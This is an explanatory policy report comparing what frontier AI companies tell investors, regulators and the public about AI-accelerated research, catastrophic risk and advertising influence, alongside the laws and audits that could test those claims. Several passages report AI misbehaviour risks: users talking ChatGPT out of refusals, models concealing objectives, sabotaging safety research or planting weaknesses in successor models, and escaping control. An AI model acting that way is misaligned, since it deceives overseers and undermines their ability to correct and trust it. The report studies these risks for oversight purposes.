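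A high-risk label would have brought strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. Microsoft and Google argued that these requirements should fall on businesses that choose to apply AI to a risky purpose, which in OpenAI's case would have been its own customers.

OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It argued that a separate duty to label AI content was enough. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment, but larger companies were lobbying too, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's request mattered.

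OpenAI publicly asked for regulation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, then toured world capitals calling for global rules. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told TIME that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but objected when they proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

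Under the same-claim test, the two positions are about different systems and periods. The white paper was about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which already existed, while Altman was mostly talking about more powerful future systems. OpenAI made this distinction itself in its May 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed international oversight above a high threshold of capability and no licences or audits for weaker models. "High-risk" was also a legal category, so its meaning depended on the forum, as the meaning of "disabled" did in the Cleveland case. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, and that the draft law and the technology had changed since.

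According to the European Commission's record of a meeting, OpenAI told officials in March 2023 that it could adjust a model's instructions so that it refused to explain, for example, how to make dangerous substances. Researchers had shown that users could talk ChatGPT out of such refusals. OpenAI's statement was literally true because it concerned what a developer can instruct a model to do, not how reliably the model follows those instructions. To judge how much protection this offered, officials would have needed to know how often the refusals failed.

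### Anthropic's figures on AI research

In 2026, AI that speeds up AI research is the capability that matters most to both investors and regulators. It appeals to investors because a company's engineers get more done and its next model may arrive sooner, but it gives regulators less time to check each model before the next one. For regulators, it may also mark the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also called this potentially dangerous in December 2025.

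Anthropic has published the most figures. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by two Anthropic staff members, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that evidence has to come from inside the companies. Fortune (2026) reported its main figures: Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025.

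In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of its own models under its safety policy. The company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, it told the public that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic based this figure on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

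Anthropic gave investors different numbers in the amended prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports two of them: Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

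The table shows these alongside two figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times | July to September | Investors |
| How much faster staff felt they worked | About 12 times | October | METR, from internal polls |
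| Share of research and development that Claude led | 26% | August | The public and governments |
| Speed of research with AI's help | Less than 2 times | February to July | The public, in the risk report |
| Speed at which models improved, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | October | The public, from METR |

An investor who read only the first row would have a very different picture of the company from a regulator who read only the fourth, though both figures may be accurate. The figures use different measures and cover different periods, much as a 20% lift and a rise of 0.2 percentage points can describe the same ad's effect.

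A simple model shows how a huge rise in code can go with a modest rise in research speed. Suppose an engineer spends half of each project on coding and half on everything else, and AI speeds up only the coding, by a factor of s. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

This is 1.96 if s is 45, and it can never exceed 2. If each project still needed the same amount of code, code output couldn't more than double either. So when output rises 45 times, either engineers are writing much more code for each project or AI has sped up the rest of the work too. A similar point came up in the discussion of an analysis in which Kwa, a METR researcher, gave a personal view of what the eightfold figure implied.

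Much of the extra code may have little value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers might be less than twice as productive as before, because AI lets people produce very low-value code with little effort. Journalists can confuse the amount of code with productivity. *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), from the Brazilian site TecStudio, presents the prospectus's figure for code as a 45-fold rise in productivity.

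Even Anthropic's two figures for code may not be comparable. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, describes the earlier figure as the output of a typical engineer. The later one is an average, which a few engineers running many AI agents could raise. If both figures did use the same measure, output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second quarter and the third.

### One risk report in two versions

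Anthropic's August risk report provides the closest thing to a matched pair of statements, because the company wrote a public version and a private one that METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true speed-up above 2 plausible.

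The two passages describe the same systems, effect and period to different audiences. They are consistent, because a company whose best estimate is 1.9 can truthfully write "not yet" 2. But readers of the public version didn't learn how close the estimate was to 2 or how unsure Anthropic was of it. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

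The difference affects how safe the company looks under its own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report, in February, which makes the two reports harder to compare. METR had been more critical of the February report, finding in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff was small and coarsely worded. METR (2026) had the same doubts about how staff would answer any such survey.

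METR's estimate is also uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Benchmark scores alone gave about 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI but called this figure subjective. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and wrote that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away.

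Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold training data and benchmark scores, but a weaker reason to leave out one sentence of doubt about whether the speed-up exceeded a factor of 2, even though that sentence would tell competitors something.

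Two earlier claims also made the threshold look far away. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions how a fourfold gain in staff productivity could fit with Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40-fold. The post's own guess is that a fivefold speed-up of staff would be enough, and it takes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about eightfold. By October, METR was estimating that progress had doubled when staff felt only 12 times faster. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but they suggest that Anthropic had overestimated how much more AI would have to help staff to double progress.

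### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An announcement like this doesn't show how much faster the company's research is moving.

The share of tasks that its agents complete would be more informative, but it depends on which tasks researchers give them. If researchers assign only work they expect the agents to manage, the share will be high. If they assign much harder work as the agents improve, the share could stay the same.

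The natural comparison is with the risk ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which stopped covering persuasion in 2025 but still covers AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way for it to reach "Critical" is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

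An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so OpenAI could announce that it had built an intern and deny that it had built a mid-career engineer without contradicting itself. To check both claims, a regulator would need a rating of the same models that OpenAI was calling an intern. The company rated GPT-5 below "High" in August 2025, but that was more than a year before the announcement. There is also no agreed measure of the gap between an intern and a mid-career engineer. An agent that completes half of its tasks might save a researcher hours or waste them, depending on how long it takes to find the failures.

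In 2025 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he expected that automating the work of an AI researcher would take a few more years. Because he was talking about future systems, the company could, without contradicting his forecast, tell a regulator that AI was not yet speeding up its research.

Even two statements about the same model can seem to conflict when both are true. Suppose that each new model takes twice as much research work as the last, and that AI agents do half of it. The staff do as much work as before and finish the model on schedule. Without AI, it would have taken them twice as long. The company could accurately tell a regulator that its progress had not sped up and tell investors that AI was a major factor in that progress. A regulator could resolve the difference by asking how long the latest model would have taken without AI.

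### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told them that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

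Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, or 28%. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, devoted 38 pages out of more than 250 to risks, or about 15%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and the one in Meta's IPO filing at 15,600. A longer section isn't necessarily more candid, and SpaceX's filing also covers rockets and satellites.

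Anthropic presented its models' coding work both as a sign of progress and as a risk. Investors learned that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions. In a public document, Anthropic also wrote that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do safety research. It warned that if those models misbehaved, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. A company trying to hide its system's power from regulators would not publish this.

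The prospectus, written for investors, is more alarming than the August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, explains that the company rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. The company also kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

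| | Risk report, August 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | The public and policymakers | Investors |
| Models | Those Anthropic was using up to July | Present and future AI, including other companies' |
| Severe harm | Low risk | Possible, up to a threat to humanity |
| Hidden behaviour | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour |

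Under the same-claim test, the statements in both rows about harm can all be true. This summer's models could pose a low risk while later ones pose a grave risk, and models can get better at hiding things without yet being good at it. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", which is relevant to anyone reading the "low" rating. In the risk report, it acknowledged a related limitation, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

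Anthropic's calls for a slowdown are harder to reconcile with its plans to grow. Anthropic (2026) reports that it confidentially sent its draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June. Three days later, it published the post urging AI companies to prepare for a pause. Nolan notes that the prospectus also covers the company's infrastructure plans. Anthropic says it would slow down along with its competitors but not alone. It wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated. This position is consistent, but investors paying for growth have a reason to hope the coordination never happens.

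### Why the comparison with advertising is imperfect

Securities law gives companies selling shares to the American public reasons to disclose dangers. They must describe the main factors that make the investment risky, and under the Securities Act of 1933 investors can sue if a registration statement omits an important fact. A specific warning can also help a company defend itself later, because an investor who bought shares after reading 93 pages of risks will find it hard to claim that the company failed to disclose one of them. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers preparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's offerings would phrase the possible end of civilisation.

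A risk factor also describes a danger to shareholders. Anthropic warned, for example, that rapid progress might outrun its safety measures and lead to accidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". A serious accident or a strict regulator could lower the value of its shares. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

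Other companies offer less to compare. No OpenAI prospectus appears to be public yet. In July 2025, xAI told the EU that it would sign only the safety chapter of a voluntary code for general-purpose AI and that other parts would harm innovation. The same month, Musk presented xAI's Grok 4 model as better than PhD level in every subject. These statements can't be compared directly because one is about rules and the other is about the model's ability.

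Unlike an advertising platform, a frontier AI company may also gain when officials believe its system is powerful. They may buy its models for defence, treat its staff as essential advisers, or write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If these gains outweigh the burden of regulation, the two-audience model predicts that the company will tell everyone its system is very powerful, whether or not this is true. Comparing its documents would then not reveal any exaggeration, because they would all make the same claim.

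### Are the warnings marketing?

Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that critics see Anthropic's safety warnings as strategic positioning, since warning that a product might threaten humanity implies that it is very capable. This is close to Vinsel's complaint about critics of social media, except that here the company supplies both the hype and the criticism. In the autumn, The State of AI, a site about the industry, argued more specifically that talk of existential risk had for five years carried unusually little downside for Anthropic and had set it apart from its competitors, but that the company would soon have to put its beliefs into a document that its officers and directors signed.

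Anthropic signed the document containing these warnings, but the law encourages them, so its signature is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. The risk factors also describe what might happen without committing the company to an estimate of how likely it is. Anthropic's leaders have been more definite elsewhere. Nolan reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, a statement that seems unlikely to help sell shares.

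Decisions that lose a company business are better evidence of what it believes than its statements are. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to national security. Anthropic gave up business and took on a long court fight. This suggests that it means what it says about some limits on how customers use its models, but those limits don't concern whether the models might escape control.

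Other readers think the warnings are right but too mild. CFR's writer argued in June that Anthropic had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling self-improving AI. Scientific American, however, reported that some critics were unconvinced by the company's warning. METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled supports the narrower claim that AI is speeding up research, though it can't show how dangerous this will be.

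A warning can be sincere and also attract investors, and the people who write it may not know which reason kept it in the final draft. Regulators need to know whether Anthropic's warnings are true, even if they never learn why the company makes them.

### Enforcement against exaggerated claims

American authorities have punished companies for falsely telling investors that they had AI. In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 for claiming to use its clients' data in an AI system that picked investments, when it had no such system. Global Predictions paid $175,000 for false claims that included calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

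The SEC's case against Presto Automation in January 2025 was its first major case against a listed company over misleading claims about AI. Presto sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders and claimed that it removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. For a time, the technology also belonged to another company. The SEC imposed no fine, citing factors that included Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

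In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. Saniger had raised more than $42 million after telling investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on any website. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

In all these cases, investigators could check whether the AI existed and did the job. Frontier AI companies' claims are harder to test this way because the AI plainly exists and the dispute is over how to measure its effect. Anthropic could be right that each engineer contributes 45 times as much code and still give investors an exaggerated idea of how fast its research is moving. The SEC would have to show that this impression was misleading and mattered to investors.

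Securities law can also punish a company for playing down a danger, but only in what it tells investors. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when it had known for more than two years that Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data improperly. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that told investors it might lose control of a system when it already had.

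Nobody in these cases was punished for telling a regulator that a system was weaker than it was. A company might tell investors that AI had tripled the speed of its research, but tell a safety agency that the speed had barely changed. The SEC could act if the statement to investors was false. If investors were told the truth and the statement to the safety agency was false, the agency would need a different law, such as California's rule against false statements about catastrophic risk.

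## Legal duties and audits that can test a company's account

AI companies hold most of the evidence about how their systems influence users. Several laws let regulators, auditors or researchers ask for that evidence, though lawmakers wrote most of these laws for other purposes.

### Evidence behind a sales claim

In the United States, an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Under the FTC's policy (1984), a firm without a "reasonable basis" for its claim breaks the law even if the claim later proves true, although the agency may then decide not to sue.

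The evidence a company needs depends on the claim. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests. For other claims, the agency considers factors such as the cost of getting evidence, the consequences of a false claim and what experts in the field think is reasonable. Experts would want a test with a control group to support a claim that ads raise purchases by 20%, so a dashboard of attributed sales probably wouldn't be enough. The rule also covers what an ad implies. For example, "Customers earned three times what they spent" could imply that the ads caused all those sales.

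A company that advertises persuasive results should therefore have evidence on file that the FTC can request by informal letter or formal demand. The agency used to publicly demand evidence from whole industries, but stopped because this cost a lot and led to little enforcement. It now asks companies individually and in private, so outsiders rarely see the evidence.

State attorneys general can make similar demands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that several of them asked OpenAI in June for information on a wide range of topics, and that the company said it was cooperating. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (2026), from the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, reports that 42 attorneys general asked about OpenAI's advertising claims, its methods of keeping users engaged and its chatbot's sycophancy. If that is right, the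 same investigators could compare the company's advertising claims with its internal tests.

Companies don't need evidence for vague praise. Under its policy on deception, the FTC (1983) generally doesn't pursue puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "The smartest way to reach shoppers" is puffery, but "raises purchases by 20%" is a factual claim. "Proven to drive results" implies that someone has done a test, even though it sounds vague.

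The rule also protects business customers, though it may protect sophisticated ones less. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A professional ad buyer knows that a figure for return on ad spend usually comes from attribution, but the owner of a garden shop may not. In 2024 the agency took action against Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools, over its claims about what the scanners could detect.

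Advertisers can also sue. In 2024 a federal appeals court let them pursue a class action alleging that Meta's estimates of how many people an ad could reach counted accounts instead of people. Competitors can sue over false advertising, but they generally have to show that a claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can act if the seller had no evidence for it.

American law requires more evidence when a company claims its product works than when it denies that the product influences people. A company that tells a senator its ads have little effect has no equivalent duty to support that statement with evidence. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, but a company that has never looked for an effect can truthfully say it has seen no evidence of one.

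### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to requiring evidence for both. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to elections, children and users' mental well-being, and to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent annual audit, in which the auditor can demand data and question staff. A company that breaches the DSA risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 1% for giving the European Commission misleading information in reply to a request.

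In a press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the compliance deadline as the end of November, but the Commission's own notice allows four months, until January 2027. OpenAI therefore did not have to produce a new risk assessment or audit in November, and the absence of one is not evidence that it is hiding anything.

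OpenAI has published its user numbers and general transparency reports because lighter duties already applied to ChatGPT's search function. The public may have to wait much longer for its risk assessment. Companies must send the assessment to the Commission promptly but can wait to publish it until three months after they receive the audit. The first platforms under the Act assessed their risks in August 2023 and published the results in November 2024. If OpenAI took as long, its first assessment would appear in about April 2028.

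It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on the search function, which had 159.1 million EU users, and that many conversations never involve a web search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. This matters for influence because a user who becomes attached to ChatGPT or takes its advice about a medicine may never use it to search the web.

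OpenAI will have to cover its advertising system in the assessment and publish a searchable library of its ads. The library must show who paid for each ad and how many people it reached. Nobody could calculate lift from this, because it leaves out the baseline and the percentage-point rise. In November the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, welcomed the Commission's plan to write guidelines on these libraries, mainly to help catch scams.

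Researchers may be able to get the missing numbers. The Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can collect publicly visible data from the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. A researcher could likewise request the results of OpenAI's holdout tests, but only to study a systemic risk such as harm to minors, and ordinary shopping might not qualify. Access can also be slow or incomplete. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*.

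### What earlier platform reports disclosed

Social media companies have completed several rounds of these assessments but have disclosed little about how strongly their products affect people. Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* compares the 2023–2025 reports for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Meta did not treat addictive design as a separate risk for either of its platforms. It wrote that it had not listed effects on physical and mental health as their own risk area because they were relevant to every kind of problem. Its reports contain no dedicated analysis of how features that keep people engaged affect their well-being, although "teen time spent" had once been a company goal.

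TikTok named ten systemic risks in 2023, none of them about excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the Commission opened an investigation that covered addictive design, TikTok added online well-being to the list, with measures such as a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. In 2025 it renamed the category "online engagement" but left the measures largely unchanged. Isola thinks the timing reflects pressure from regulators, which is plausible, though TikTok doesn't link the two.

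In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the Act. TikTok can still contest the finding. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission believed TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. If the finding stands, TikTok's assessment was incomplete because the company ignored evidence of influence, even if nothing in the assessment was false.

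Other reviewers found similar gaps. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) concludes that companies in the first round of assessments largely neglected the role of design and were vague about the data and methods they used. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, found that platforms paid too little attention to polarisation and to identifying political ads when assessing election risks.

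Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 services had audits in 2024 and that all but one of the audit reports included negative conclusions. But the audits test compliance with the Act, so an auditor can fail a company over a missing procedure or pass one whose product strongly affects its users. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the documents don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

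The 2026 reports published so far, which are not the full set, contain more about generative AI. Scott and Jahangir found that Google had added the risk of users forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly described the problem as one of images made elsewhere, even though it is under investigation over images from its own chatbot, Grok. TikTok disclosed that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Without the total number of AI-generated videos, readers cannot tell what share it labelled.

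### Why denial can pay under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has several conditions, and a company's own sales claims can help to prove one of them:

| What the ban requires | What a proven 20% lift in purchases would show |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Nothing about the technique |
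| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | Little, since honest information also changes decisions |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | That the ads had this effect on the extra buyers |
| This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Nothing, for most products |

The ban applies if distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect, so a company can't escape it just by saying it meant no harm. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative. A company with a 20% lift therefore has a good defence if it argues that its ads persuade people honestly and do no serious harm, but this requires evidence about its techniques and the harm. The company never has to produce that evidence if it can convince the regulator that its ads change nobody's decisions, so it has a reason to deny more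 influence than it needs to.

The developers of the most capable models face a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can meet it by following the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation". The code defines this as enabling the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect as particular concerns.

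OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own Preparedness Framework, but a few months later it signed the code, which commits it to assess manipulation in Europe. Under the code, a developer can proceed if it finds that the risk is low, but must add safeguards or hold back the model if it finds the risk unacceptable. The developer also does much of the testing. The British persuasion experiments showed that a model's effect depends heavily on how developers train and instruct it, so a developer that tests only the default settings may get a reassuringly low result.

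Under the code, developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to deal with the risk. Officials could compare a report's account of persuasion with the company's advertising claims, but outsiders usually could not.

### False statements under California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

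The rule doesn't depend on the audience, so it could apply to a prospectus, a sales page or a letter to a regulator. But it covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

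Most claims about influence fall outside this definition. It would not cover a chatbot that shifted an election or made a million teenagers miserable. It might cover one that ran a billion-dollar fraud by itself, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretences. It could also cover a false statement about how much AI speeds up research, if the statement misled people about the risk of losing control, but a court would have to decide that.

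The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers to make false statements, but the penalty applies only to large developers.

In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research for models with this rating, and that the company had released the model without them.

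OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report. It interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that internal experts agreed. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

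Under the same-claim test, a high benchmark score contradicts OpenAI's denial only if both concern the same kind of autonomy, and the company has no agreed measure of it. That ambiguity may help OpenAI more against a charge of making false statements, which the good-faith exemption covers, than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 penalises large developers separately for that failure, with no such exemption. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

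In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced on 15 November that California is suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit follows cybersecurity incidents and doesn't concern influence on users, but documents from it could show how the company's public assurances compared with what its staff knew.

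### An audit, step by step

An auditor with legal powers could test a company's account of its influence much more directly than any of these laws now requires. Suppose a company tells advertisers, "In a controlled test, ads in our chatbot raised purchases by 22%," but tells a regulator, "In a controlled test, ads in our chatbot did not increase purchases."

The auditor first collects the company's claims from sales presentations, pages behind a login and letters to officials, and looks for pairs that describe the same thing. In this example, both claims are about purchases by German adults who saw an ad in spring 2026, so they match.

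Next, the auditor requests the test behind each statement. Each statement accurately describes one test. Both tests compared 50,000 people who saw the ads with 50,000 who didn't, and 1.00% of those who didn't see them bought something. Among those who did, 1.22% bought something in the test for advertisers and 0.98% in the test for the regulator.

The auditor then looks for tests that the company didn't report. Asking staff for a list is not enough, so the auditor searches the software's own records of when it split users into random groups. The records show 20 tests of the same design, with an average lift of 10%. Chance can explain why two of them look so different:

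- Standard error of one test's lift ≈ √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 50,000) / 0.01 = about 6.3 percentage points
- The highest and lowest of 20 results typically lie about 1.9 standard errors from the average, or 12 points
- Typical highest result = 10% + 12% = 22%
- Typical lowest result = 10% − 12% = −2%

The company had given its best result to advertisers and its worst to the regulator. It could have done this without falsifying anything, and an auditor who saw only the two reports would have found nothing wrong with either. The combined results of all 20 tests indicate a lift of about 7% to 13%.

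To check that the company's records are reliable, the auditor sets the outcome and the method of analysis, then reruns the holdout experiment in the autumn with a million people in each group. This time 1.00% of the control group and 1.09% of those who saw the ads buy something, a lift of 9% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 12%). The new test covers a different period, so it can't prove what happened in spring, but its result is consistent with the average of the earlier tests and makes both of the company's statements look misleading.

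The auditor also interviews the sales and policy staff separately and asks who chose each test and what other results they had seen. The answers should show whether a policy lawyer picked the lowest of all 20 results or received only that one. The auditor should interview both teams before either learns what the other has said, so that they can't agree on a story.

Finally, the company issues one statement for all audiences, signed by a senior executive: "In autumn 2026, ads in our chatbot raised the share of German adult viewers who bought the advertised products from 1.00% to 1.09%. This is a lift of 9% (6% to 12%), or about 9,000 extra buyers per 10 million viewers." Sales staff can still call 9% an excellent result, and lawyers can call 0.09 percentage points small, but both must include the full statement. As in the two-audience model, a smaller penalty can deter lying when the company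 has to give everyone the same statement.

This procedure works best for quick, countable outcomes like purchases. Measuring emotional dependence on a companion chatbot would take months, and an auditor could not ethically make a lonely person more dependent as a test. The auditor might be able to test one feature instead, for example by switching off notifications for a random group of users and comparing their chatbot use with other users'.

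### Proposals for independent AI audits

No existing or proposed audit of AI companies does all of this. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to the California Assembly, this requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed the requirement. Under the final law, large developers only have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk.

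In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which outside auditors would use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are a partial example of auditors' access to confidential information, but Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily.

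| Audit | Status | What the auditor checks | Compares claims to different audiences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Compulsory every year | Compliance with the Act | Not routinely |
| Early SB 53 | Dropped | Compliance with the developer's own safety protocol | No |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposed | Safety and security claims and practices | Only if the claims concern safety or security |
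| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | Voluntary | Risks from automated research | Compared public and private versions of one report |

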